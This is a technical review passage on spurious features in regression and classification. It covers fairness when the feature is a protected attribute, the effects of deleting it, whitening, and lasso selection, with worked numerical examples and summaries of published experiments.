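When minority examples make up 5% of the data, the average output on them initially moves towards the wrong class if s is 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With a minority of 25%, s needs to be twice as strong to have this effect. In a version where strengths vary between examples, the effect depends on the example, so a minority photograph with a clear bird and a faint background may be learned correctly from the start.

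The condition essentially describes the start of gradient descent in linear regression, with strength as the variance of a feature and 1 − 2π as its correlation with the label. It is not necessary for reliance. In the running example, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, so the model learns the core feature faster from the start, but C still rises to 0.27.

Fazla and Hashemi trained a 50-layer image network on Waterbirds and tested it on the birds and backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, the network's output settled much earlier for the background alone than for the bird alone. This supports the predicted order, but only for the largest majority group of one dataset. They also trained a linear model on artificial data and reported that the peak loss on minority examples changed where the condition predicts. In that test the strengths multiply the inputs directly, so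 by their own theory the condition should use the *squares* of the strengths.

The analysis motivates the paper's method for choosing training examples, which scores the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. Many other methods treat a high loss as a sign of a difficult example, but the loss may be high only because the background is unusual.

### Which predictions carry over

The best-supported prediction is that a stronger correlation increases reliance, or at least prolongs it. The difficulty of the core feature, which has no equivalent in linear regression, also matters. In synthetic experiments, *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) found reliance only when the features were strongly dependent, and not even then if the task was easy. Harder tasks led to more reliance in a network of fixed size, and larger networks relied on the spurious feature less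 at a fixed difficulty.

C also rises and then falls during training in the parity experiments. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted class and the spurious feature on data where the core and spurious features are independent. C for the predicted class is this correlation multiplied by 1 − 2π. The correlation rose early in training, and it must be zero once the network predicts the core parity perfectly. So the predictions can stop depending on s, as they do in least squares with plenty of data, even while the network still has neurons that detect s.

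High variance is a less reliable predictor of which features a network will use. Variance predicts the order in which features are learned in linear regression and in the kernel regime. In the XOR model, however, every coordinate has the same variance, so variance cannot explain why the network learns s first.

The main evidence on how a ridge penalty affects a trained network is Bombari and Mondelli's two-layer experiment, in which C stayed substantial near λ = 0. None of these studies tests whether the formula for C correctly predicts the size of the reliance in a network that learns its features, or whether C is still rising at the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary loss. The studies of learned features all use classification. The factor 4π(1 − π) suggests that a shortcut would slow a network down in regression too, but these studies do not test this with continuous labels.

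## Which groups bear the errors, and does deleting the feature help?

Relying on a spurious feature and making larger errors for one group are separate problems. A model can use a person's group and still be equally accurate for every group, or ignore it and be much less accurate for one group. Deleting the spurious feature s stops the model from using it directly, but can lower the error for some groups and raise it for others.

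### C when s is a protected attribute

A spurious feature can be a personal attribute as well as a background. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models can use gender or race as a spurious feature and then make systematic errors on minority subgroups. Bombari and Mondelli point out that if s is the protected attribute, C extends an earlier fairness metric from classification to regression.

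Suppose s is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, the two groups have shares p₁ and p₀, and the model puts weight w on s. Then

C = p₀p₁ × w × (difference between the groups' mean labels)

The weight w is how much a prediction changes if only the person's group changes. A model gives equal treatment in this sense if w is zero.

To see how this differs from equal error rates, take two equally large groups and one core input with a true weight of 1 and a mean that is 1 higher in one group. A model that uses only the core input predicts an average gap of 1 between the groups, which is correct. A model with a weight of 0.8 on the core input and 0.2 on the group predicts the same average gap. Its excess loss is also equal in both groups, provided the core input varies equally within them. But two people with the same core input get predictions 0.2 apart if they belong to different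 groups, and C is 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.05.

Equal treatment doesn't guarantee equal errors either. If one group's labels are noisier, a model that doesn't use group membership will have a higher error on that group, even though C is zero.

C can also miss unequal treatment, because it is zero whenever both groups have the same mean label, however large w is. Khani and Liang's robust error, which considers every value of s for each person, would detect the difference as long as it raises someone's loss. They relate this error to counterfactual notions of fairness, which concern whether two similar people get different losses because of a sensitive feature. Statistical notions compare losses between groups and guarantee nothing to an individual. Khani and Liang acknowledge many objections to counterfactual reasoning about attributes that a person cannot change.

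Often the model doesn't receive the protected attribute but does receive stand-ins for it, such as a postcode. C then measures reliance on the stand-ins, provided they add nothing once the core feature is known. It doesn't count information about the group that the core feature itself carries, so the model above that uses only the core input has a C of zero but still predicts a gap of 1.

### A gap without a spurious feature

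Errors can differ between groups even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious correlation. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2025) derive exact high-dimensional formulas for this difference in ridge regression. Their model has two groups, each with normally distributed inputs and its own input covariance, true weights and label noise.

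They compare one model trained on everyone with two separate models, each trained and tested on one group. The gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' excess losses. Training a shared model amplifies bias if the ratio of its gap to the separate models' gap exceeds 1. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English language learners, instead uses "bias amplification" to mean that the disparity in a model's *predictions* exceeds the disparity in its training data.

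The simplest case has unlimited data and no penalty. Let the inputs be uncorrelated, with variance 2 in one group and 1 in the other, and let the two vectors of true weights differ by a vector of squared length 1. A separate model for each group then recovers that group's true weights exactly. A shared model fit by least squares learns a weighted average of the two vectors, with two thirds from the high-variance group and one third from the other. The excess loss is 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 in the high-variance group and 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44 in the low-variance group.

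With limited data, label noise works in the opposite direction. It causes errors in the weights that the groups share, and these errors affect predictions more for groups whose inputs vary more. The table applies the formulas of Subramonian and colleagues to two equally large groups with a noise variance of 1.

| Inputs per training example | Separate models, either group | Shared model, high-variance group | Shared model, low-variance group |
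|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Which group has the larger error therefore depends on the amount of data. With four examples per input, the two groups' errors differ by 0.18 under the shared model and are equal under separate models, yet each group has a lower error with the shared model.

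This makes the ratio a poor guide to harm. It is infinite in that last case because the separate models have no gap. For one family of covariances, Subramonian and colleagues derive an approximate ratio of c/|c − 1|, where c is the ratio of the two groups' noise variances. This approximation also becomes infinite when the variances are equal, however small the gap is.

### How penalty and model size change the gap

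Subramonian and colleagues multiply the inputs by a random matrix and run ridge regression on the resulting features. This amounts to a two-layer network with a random first layer and no nonlinear activation. They vary the model's size by changing the number of these features, which equals the number of weights to fit.

If there are more inputs than examples, the shared model's gap peaks when it has as many weights as examples, just enough to fit the data exactly. Each separate model has only half the data, so the gap between the separate models peaks at half that size. The ratio of the shared gap to the separate gap is therefore below 1 at the smaller size and highest at the larger one. Some of the apparent effect of model size comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of data, but in very large models the ratio still levels off above 1.

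When there are fewer inputs than examples, the shared model's gap generally shrinks as the model grows. When there are about as many inputs as examples, the gap grows with model size and then levels off at a much higher value.

They tested the ridge penalty with three inputs for every four examples and equal noise. In models with more weights than examples, the ratio was generally above 1 and rose as the penalty fell. In models with fewer weights than examples, it was generally below 1 and fell as the penalty fell. When the numbers of weights and examples were similar, an intermediate penalty gave the lowest ratio. Because early stopping resembles a ridge penalty, they expect training time to have similar effects.

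Under a very heavy penalty the ratio is about 1, but only because every model's predictions are close to zero. In the table's setting, where the true weights have average squared lengths of 2 and 3, a model with all weights at zero has an excess loss of 4 in the high-variance group and 3 in the other, so the gap is 1 whether or not the groups share a model.

A heavier penalty can therefore reduce this kind of amplification in a large model even if it increases C. The theory doesn't connect the two directly. It assumes that the groups' covariances and the covariances of their true weights all share the same eigenvectors, and Subramonian and colleagues note that this rules out the kind of spurious feature that Khani and Liang study.

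Simulations with 400 examples closely matched the formulas. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, Subramonian and colleagues treated colour as the group and assigned it at random, so it carried no information about the label. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green digits. Training a separate image network for each colour produced a large gap between the groups, but training one shared network produced a small gap, because the cleaner red examples also helped it classify green digits. Sharing a model can reduce a gap as well as create one. However, the test varied only the label noise, so it gives little evidence about groups that need different weights.

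They also studied a minority group that makes up 10% of the data and has some inputs that don't vary in the majority. In some settings, the minority's error stayed above the majority's at every large model size. These extra inputs help determine the minority's labels, so they are not spurious. The model does badly on the minority because it has too few examples to learn the weights of these inputs.

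Imbalance can also make training slow. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on the majority alone, then on all the data, about 3% of which came from the minority. In the second stage, the weights moved by only 0.6% of their total length, but this took an average of 469 passes over the data. A model that looks almost fully trained may therefore still have most of its learning about the minority left to do.

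### Deleting s when data are scarce

Khani and Liang show that deleting a spurious feature can raise the error when there are fewer training examples than core inputs x, even if the feature adds no information once x is known and the labels have no noise. In their setting, the label is y = θ*ᵀx, where θ* now holds only the true core weights, and the single spurious feature is s = β*ᵀx. They train the model by minimum-norm interpolation.

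Their smallest example has two core inputs, with θ* = [2, 2] and β* = [1, α]. The only training example is x = [1, 0], so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit it are [2, 0]. With s, weights of 1 on the first core input and 1 on s also fit it, and their squares add up to 2 instead of 4.

Since s equals x₁ + αx₂, the model with s makes the same predictions as a model with weights [2, α] on the core inputs. Both the model with s and the model without it have the correct weight on the first input. The second input does not vary in the training data, and its weight is 0 in the model without s and α in the model with s. The true weight is 2, so deleting s raises the error if α is between 0 and 4. For example, the model with s is exactly right at α = 2 but worse than the model without s at α = −1.

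The general case works the same way. Let Π be the projection onto the directions of x that the training data cover. If s has weight w, the core weights have to fit what remains of the label, y − ws, and the smallest weights that do so are Π(θ* − wβ*). Training therefore minimises

‖Π(θ* − wβ*)‖² + w²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = θ*ᵀΠβ* / (1 + β*ᵀΠβ*)

In the small example, Π keeps only the first input, so w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The weight on s is large if the label and the spurious feature depend on the seen directions in similar ways.

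Replacing s with β*ᵀx shows that the model is equivalent to one with core weights Πθ* + w(I − Π)β*. It is exactly right in the seen directions. In the unseen directions, it uses wβ* as a stand-in for θ*, while the model without s uses zero. Write θ⊥ and β⊥ for the unseen parts of θ* and β*, and let Σxx be the covariance of the core inputs in the group on which we test. Deleting s raises that group's error exactly when

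2w β⊥ᵀΣxxθ⊥ > w² β⊥ᵀΣxxβ⊥

The groups enter through Σxx. Suppose there are three core inputs, θ* = [2, 2, 2] and β* = [1, 2, −2], and the only training example is [1, 0, 0]. The model with s is equivalent to core weights of [2, 2, −2], and the model without it has [2, 0, 0]. For a group that varies only on the second input, with variance 1, deletion raises the squared error from 0 to 4. For a group that varies only on the third, it lowers the error from 16 to 4. (Khani and Liang's text reverses which groups gain, but their formula for the error agrees with this calculation.)

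### Why a balanced dataset is no guarantee

A common remedy is to collect data in which every label occurs equally often with every value of s. This makes s uncorrelated with y, but the weight on s also depends on the core inputs.

Take four training examples, one for each combination of y = ±1 and s = ±1. Let their core vectors be perpendicular, with a squared length of 1 when s agrees with y and 2 when it disagrees. The formula gives

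w = (1 + 1 − ½ − ½) / (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) = 0.25

Fitting an example with a short core vector takes larger core weights, so using s reduces the core weights needed by more on the two examples where s agrees with the label. The model therefore relies on s even though the dataset is perfectly balanced. If s and y are also uncorrelated in the population, C is zero and does not detect this reliance.

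Khani and Liang prove that, unless the training labels are an exact multiple of s, no condition on s and y alone can determine whether deleting s helps. With the same pairs of s and y in training and testing, they can construct core inputs for which deletion lowers the error and others for which it raises it. This holds even if the label and s depend on entirely separate core inputs. These constructed cases rule out a guarantee that balancing works, but they don't show that it usually fails.

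### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested deletion on photographs by training a small neural network on 1,000 CelebA images to recognise whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. They repeated the experiment 50 times and also tried a version of self-training, explained below.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with s | Accuracy without s | Without s, after self-training |
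|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Deleting the feature reduced average accuracy by one percentage point, the loss that Khani and Liang emphasise. But it raised accuracy in the worst group by 26 points and lowered it by 11 points for people wearing both lipstick and earrings. Someone who cares most about the worst group would call this a success.

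The model with s also depended heavily on the earrings input. If an adversary could set that input to the worse value for each photograph, accuracy would fall from 83.5% to 66.7%. The model without s would stay at 82.5%.

The second test trained a logistic regression on 500 labelled Wikipedia comments to classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". Replacing these terms with a placeholder lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It also reduced the largest difference in accuracy between identity terms, from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic ones.

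The biggest changes were for comments containing "gay". Accuracy rose by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones. Deleting the feature therefore meant that fewer harmless comments were wrongly flagged, but many more toxic ones were missed.

However, the identity terms were not purely spurious. Khani and Liang found comments that would be toxic about some identities but not others, so deleting the term loses information that the rest of the comment doesn't contain. They also found biased annotations, such as a toxic label on a statement that a user is gay. Some of the accuracy lost on toxic comments may therefore have come from matching bad labels.

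### Removing s with unlabelled data

Khani and Liang's remedy, robust self-training, removes s as an input while keeping the accuracy of the model that uses it. The model with s first predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled examples. A new model then trains on both the real and predicted labels, using only the core feature.

In the linear setting, the new model learns the weights Πθ* + w(I − Π)β* if there are more unlabelled examples than core inputs. In the example with two core inputs, these weights are [2, α]. On ordinary data, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the model with s, but changing s alone no longer affects them.

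Removing s as an input solves the problem of tampering with s. It does not remove unequal errors between groups, because in theory every actual person gets the same prediction as before. C is zero for the new model only because s is no longer an input. If s were a protected attribute, the model would have learned to reconstruct its effect from the core feature.

In practice, the new CelebA network did not copy the old one so closely. It recovered most of the lost average accuracy, and its results by group stayed close to those of the model without s. The worst group did better than the linear theory predicts. On the toxic comments, self-training helped little, and accuracy was 89.6%.

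### A second spurious feature

Deleting one spurious feature can increase reliance on another, because the model may shift weight from the deleted feature to the one that remains. Suppose θ* = [2, 2, 2], and the spurious features s₁ and s₂ have β* vectors [1, −3, 0] and [1, 0, −3]. The only training example is again [1, 0, 0], so both spurious features equal 1 and the label is 2.

The smallest weights that fit the example are 2/3 on the first core input and 2/3 on each spurious feature. Deleting s₂ changes them to 1 on the first core input and 1 on s₁. Expressed in terms of the core inputs alone, the weights change from [2, −2, −2] to [2, −3, 0]. Consider two groups that each vary on only one input, with variance 1. The squared error rises from 16 to 25 for the group that varies on the second input and falls from 16 to 4 for the group that varies on the third. Deleting both spurious features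 would lower the error to 4 for both groups.

In general, each spurious weight is

wᵢ = (θ*ᵀΠβᵢ* − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ βᵢ*ᵀΠβⱼ*) / (1 + βᵢ*ᵀΠβᵢ*)

When two spurious features overlap positively in the seen directions, a positive weight on the first lowers the weight on the second. Deleting the first feature therefore increases the weight on the second.

The effect on CelebA was small but in the predicted direction. Khani and Liang compared a network that used hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with one that used only earrings. Removing hair colour lowered average accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5% and accuracy under the worst choice of the earrings input from 68.5% to 66.7%. In the group with earrings only, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites another study in which reducing one shortcut increased dependence on others.

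### When deletion is still right

In Khani and Liang's theory, deleting the feature does harm only through directions that the training data do not cover. With enough noiseless examples, the models with and without the feature both recover the true weights, so deletion changes nothing. In an experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the two models also shrank as the training set grew. With label noise and plenty of data, deletion can improve accuracy, as it did in the running example when least squares used x alone.

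Scarce data don't always make deletion harmful either. Suppose the running example had only 200 training examples and no label noise. The formulas then give minimum-norm interpolation an excess loss of 0.61 with the spurious inputs and 0.50 without them. If x and s became independent, the loss would rise to 0.75 with the spurious inputs and stay at 0.50 without them. Deletion hurts only if the spurious weights are a good enough guide to the label in the unseen directions, and here they are not.

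Deleting s also makes sense if s could change after training, or if two people with the same core feature must get the same prediction. Khani and Liang prove that, in their setting, the model without s always has the lower robust error when the size of the inputs is limited. The case for deletion is weaker if the core feature contains measurement error or, as in the toxic comments, omits something that s supplies. Average accuracy can hide changes of 20 points or more in opposite directions, so deciding whether to delete s requires error rates for each group.

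Deleting s differs from erasing every trace of a group from the core feature, which can remove information that the model needs. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, calculate the smallest possible cost of making the average predictions for two groups equal, for a model that cannot use the group directly. If the best such model predicts a gap of Δ, and its inputs explain a share R² of the variance in group membership, the squared error rises by at least

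p₀p₁Δ² / R²

For two equal groups, a gap of 0.2 and an R² of 0.25, the minimum increase in error is 0.04. For the same gap, the increase is larger when the inputs predict the group less well, because the model then has to change its predictions more to move the group averages.

In data on students, the signal that separates the groups largely reflects how much each student knows. Removing the gap between groups from a network that predicts students' answers raised its average squared error by 0.021. The model now consistently overestimates students in the group that is behind. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that a tutoring program that offers help when predicted success is low would give these students less help.

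## What reduces the reliance when the spurious feature is unlabelled?

Whitening the inputs does not require knowing which of them are spurious, unlike deleting the spurious feature s or adding noise to it (as in the CIFAR-10 experiment). If there are more examples than inputs, whitening stops a ridge penalty from moving weight onto s, but the remaining weights are noisier. A sparsity penalty can also reduce the reliance, though it sometimes favours s over the core feature x.

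### Ridge regression on whitened data

Whitening is a linear transformation that gives every direction of the data a variance of 1 and removes all correlations. It uses only the inputs, not the labels. Let Σ̂ = ZᵀZ/n be the sample covariance of the n training examples. The whitened inputs are W = ZΣ̂^(−½), so WᵀW/n = I, and ridge regression on them gives the weights

(I + λI)⁻¹ WᵀY/n = WᵀY / (n(1 + λ))

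Multiplying by Σ̂^(−½) converts these into weights on the original inputs:

θ̂ = Σ̂⁻¹ZᵀY / (n(1 + λ)) = (least squares weights) / (1 + λ)

The penalty now divides every weight by 1 + λ. Least squares gives s an average weight of zero, so C averages zero at every λ.

In terms of the original inputs, whitening replaces the penalty on squared weights with a penalty on the average squared prediction. In one pair from the running example, the true weights are 1 and 0. Moving 0.2 of the weight to the spurious partner lowers the average squared prediction by 0.064 and adds an error of 0.016. Reducing the core weight to 0.967 lowers it by the same amount but adds an error of only 0.001. Under the ordinary penalty, moving the weight added less error than shrinking the core weight for the same reduction in the penalty.

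Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the penalty on large outputs in *Gradient Starvation* is equivalent to this if the data are centred and the target output is zero.

The drawback of uniform shrinkage is that it does not filter the noise in the least squares weights. Most of that noise lies along the differences between core inputs and their partners. At its best λ of 0.10, ordinary ridge keeps 58% of the weight along these differences and 93% along the sums. Whitened ridge, at its best λ of 0.17, keeps 86% along both.

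| Running example, 2,000 examples | Average C | Excess loss, x and s correlated | Excess loss, x and s independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0 | 0.167 | 0.463 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.108 | 0.245 |
| Whitened ridge, λ = 0.17 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.361 |

Whitening removes the systematic reliance here, but whitened ridge still predicts worse than ordinary ridge, even after the correlation breaks. Whitening is more useful in the earlier example, where the label depends on a single core input that has a correlation of 0.95 with its partner. On ordinary data, whitened ridge has a slightly higher excess loss than the best ordinary ridge (0.143 against 0.124), but if the pair becomes independent, its loss is 0.15, compared with 0.48 for ordinary ridge. Whitening is therefore most useful when the signal lies in a few inputs with close spurious partners.

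### More inputs than examples

With more inputs than examples, whitening with the sample covariance gives no such protection in regression. Only one set of weights in the span of the training data fits the labels exactly, and minimum-norm interpolation already finds it, so whitening doesn't change the solution. In the running example with 400 training examples, C is 0.20 with or without whitening.

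Whitening with the *true* covariance would still work. The average weights would be half the true ones, with zero on s, and the excess loss on ordinary data would be 0.75 instead of 0.72. Since covariances don't depend on labels, someone with many unlabelled photographs could approximate the true covariance.

### Why whitening changes a classifier

Holstege and colleagues study whitening for linear classification probes, focusing on the max-margin classifier, which minimises the sum of its squared weights while giving every training example a margin (the label, +1 or −1, times the output) of at least 1. Like a ridge penalty, this objective favours high-variance directions because they need less weight.

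On whitened data, the objective becomes the average squared margin. A model that relies on the background tends to have large margins on the majority and small ones on the minority, and this objective penalises the unnecessarily large ones. If the core input equals the label exactly, a weight of 1 on it gives every example a margin of exactly 1, which minimises the objective. Holstege and colleagues use a 2023 theorem by Puli and colleagues to show that, when there are more examples than inputs, the whitened classifier puts a weight of 1 on the core input and zero on everything else.

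Their main theorem covers noisy features and more inputs than examples. The core input is the label plus noise of variance σ², and the spurious input is an attribute with the same amount of noise, multiplied by a scale γ. The correlation between attribute and label is ρ, and q weak noise inputs make memorisation possible. As n and q grow together, with q/n approaching a limit above 1, the weights approach

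core weight = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious weight = ρσ² / (γ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

With their settings of σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, these are 0.97 and 0.004. After multiplying its weight by its scale, the spurious input contributes only about 0.02 to a typical output.

These limits are the weights least squares would learn from unlimited data on the two features alone. Whitening therefore does not remove the reliance caused by noise in the core feature. At σ = 1, the core weight falls to 0.40 and the spurious input's contribution rises to 0.24.

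The limits are also optimistic for the paper's sample sizes. For 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, the formulas in the proof give a weight of about 0.64 on the core input and a spurious contribution of 0.28. The noise inputs still act as a hidden ridge penalty, which disappears only as the number of examples grows.

In the simulations, the attribute matched the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. Without whitening, accuracy fell as the number of noise inputs grew, because the classifier could use them to memorise the exceptions. With whitening, accuracy was almost perfect in every group when there were fewer noise inputs than examples, and still much higher than without whitening when there were more.

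The proof shows that this whitened classifier is the same as minimum-norm regression on the labels when there are more inputs than examples. Its advantage then comes from giving every example the same margin, which explains how whitening can help a classifier but leave a regression unchanged.

### When inputs and examples are nearly equal in number

Whitening with the sample covariance fails when there are about as many inputs as examples. Some estimated variances are then close to zero, and scaling them up to 1 greatly amplifies directions that contain only noise. In the theorem's limit, the noise inputs add a variance of about 0.01/(q/n − 1) to the output on new examples. This is 0.01 when there are twice as many noise inputs as examples, 0.05 at a ratio of 1.2 and about 1 at a ratio of 1.01, where the noise is as large as the signal.

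Holstege and colleagues address this with a nonlinear shrinkage estimator, which keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance but corrects each eigenvalue separately. For uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, the correction would pull the spread-out sample eigenvalues towards their common true value.

Whitening worsens predictions on ordinary data even with a better covariance estimate. In the running example, using the true covariance would reduce the excess loss of whitened ridge on ordinary data only from 0.143 to 0.133.

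### Birds, celebrities and sentence pairs

The benchmark tests used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its spurious attribute is the presence of negation words, because they appear disproportionately in contradictions. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on each dataset, extracted its final representation, and fitted a logistic regression with classes weighted equally. They chose the penalty by validation accuracy averaged over classes, so this comparison needed no group labels.

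On Waterbirds, whitening gave a worst-group accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher than no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than standardisation, which scales each input to a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between inputs in place. Standardisation alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. Whitening also significantly improved results on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

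The probes aligned with the highest-variance directions of the representation before whitening and with much lower-variance ones afterwards. The same shift occurred on MultiNLI, but the worst group hardly benefited. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature, and the model may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA. The shrinkage estimator had a higher average than the sample covariance on the two image datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

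Whitening adds less to methods that already reduce the reliance on high-variance directions. One such method, NeuronTune, needs no group labels. It removes coordinates of the representation that tend to be large when the network misclassifies an example. Adding whitening to NeuronTune raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds relative to standardisation but lowered it by 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

The method assumes that the spurious feature has the higher variance. If the core feature does instead, removing the preference for high-variance features can do harm. Dragutinović and colleagues call the optimiser Muon a double-edged sword for the same reason, since it learns strong and weak features at a similar rate whichever is spurious.

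### A penalty on absolute weights

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Splitting a weight of 1 into 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the sum of squares but leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged, so the lasso penalty does not favour splitting weight within a pair from the running example.

An L1 penalty can still lead a model to use a spurious feature that stands in for several core inputs at once. Suppose the label is the sum of two independent core inputs, and the spurious feature s has a covariance of 0.6 with each. All three inputs have variance 1. The covariance with the label is then 1.2 for s and 1 for each core input. As the penalty decreases from a level at which every weight is zero, s enters the model first because it has the highest covariance with the label. A weight of 1 on s gives similar predictions to a weight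 of 0.6 on each core input, but incurs a smaller penalty because the absolute weights sum to 1 instead of 1.2.

With unlimited data, the covariances determine the whole path. Let κ be the strength of the penalty relative to half the average squared error.

| κ | Weight on each core input | Weight on s | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
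| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight on s is positive at every κ between 0 and 1.2. C peaks at 0.60, higher than the 0.47 that ridge regression reaches on the same data. *Preconditioning to comply with the Irrepresentable Condition* (Jia and Rohe, 2012) uses this covariance matrix to show that the lasso can fail with 10,000 examples and very little noise.

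Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, prove that a single condition largely determines whether the lasso finds the right inputs as data accumulate. They call it the irrepresentable condition. It requires every entry of

Σsx Σxx⁻¹ sign(θx*)

to lie strictly between −1 and 1, where x includes only core inputs with nonzero weights. The first two factors give the weights of the best linear prediction of s from x. The condition adds these up, with a minus sign wherever the true core weight is negative. In the example the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails.

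The signs of the true core weights can decide whether the lasso excludes a spurious feature. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 examples in which a third input was two thirds of each core input plus noise. The lasso selected the third input first and never dropped it when the true core weights were 2 and 3, but could exclude it when they were −2 and 3, because the two contributions cancelled.

They attribute the failure to excessive shrinkage. The penalty makes the core weights too small, and the model compensates by using a correlated input, much as it does under a ridge penalty.

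The condition holds in the running example, because each spurious input depends on only one core input and the sum is 0.8. But it rarely holds for arbitrary correlations when many inputs matter. When Zhao and Yu drew random covariance matrices for 32 inputs, half of them relevant, it held in 1.3% of cases. With 256 inputs, an eighth of them relevant, it held in 19.5%. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) notes that highly correlated inputs can easily violate it.

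### Whitening before the lasso

Whitening can make the irrepresentable condition hold, but ordinary whitening mixes the inputs, so the lasso would select mixtures rather than individual inputs. Jia and Rohe avoid this by left-multiplying both the data matrix and the labels by a matrix that makes the data matrix's columns uncorrelated. Each column still corresponds to its original input, and the condition always holds when there are at least as many examples as inputs.

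According to *A note relating ridge regression and OLS p-values to preconditioned sparse penalized regression* (2014), the lasso on whitened data moves each least squares weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that would cross it. Ridge divides the same weights by a constant. Both methods therefore keep the noise of least squares.

Noise in the least squares weights makes selection nearly impossible in the running example. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.024, and a typical true core weight is 0.05. A threshold of 0.048 would remove about 95% of the spurious weights, but also about 60% of the core weights if their true values are normally distributed. The irrepresentable condition guarantees correct selection only with much more data.

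Preconditioning does better when few inputs matter. Jia and Rohe simulated 250 examples with 20 relevant inputs and up to 32,768 inputs in total. With 32,768 inputs and the two higher levels of correlation, the first ten inputs selected after preconditioning included two or three irrelevant ones, while the first ten selected by the ordinary lasso and by each of three other methods included at least eight. Like whitening, preconditioning did badly when there were about as many inputs as examples.

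*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) orders the inputs before removing their correlations. Its guarantee holds only if each relevant input comes before the irrelevant ones correlated with it, so the result depends on how well the initial ranking separates core features from spurious ones.

### Penalties that suppress the core feature

A penalty can also remove the wrong feature. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies the case where a model's user knows some of the core inputs but cannot tell the other core inputs from spurious ones. The paper analyses five penalties. The lasso and ridge penalties apply only to the inputs of unknown status. The EYE penalty encourages weight on the known core inputs and sparsity elsewhere. The other two are ridge penalties that shrink inputs less if they appear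 to cause the label. The experiments test one of these two, causal effect regularisation.

In their synthetic data, the label is 4k₁ − 0.5k₂ + u₁ + 2u₂, where k₁ and k₂ are known core inputs and u₁ and u₂ are unknown core inputs. The spurious input depends on the core inputs or the label during training, but is independent noise at test time. When it depended only on the known inputs, every penalty removed it from the linear model, because the known inputs already supplied its information and were penalized little or not at all.

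When the spurious input was −0.5k₂ + u₁ + 2u₂, the lasso put almost all the weight on it instead of on u₁ and u₂, which is the failure the irrepresentable condition describes. On standardised inputs, a weight of 2.3 on the spurious input replaces weights of 1 on u₁ and 2 on u₂. Ridge split the weight among the three inputs. Only causal effect regularisation worked, but the experimenters had set the spurious input's effect to 0.001 and every other input's to 1. Its success shows what a penalty can do when the experimenters know almost perfectly which input is spurious.

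Another experiment varied the correlation between the spurious input and the unknown core inputs. The table shows the average squared error on test data.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | Lasso | Ridge | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
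| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

Ridge was worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. The lasso did well in every row but the last. Training error was almost zero throughout, even where test error was large. This is possible only if the spurious input was very nearly an exact combination of the other inputs. The training data then could not determine the weights, so they depended on the choice of penalty.

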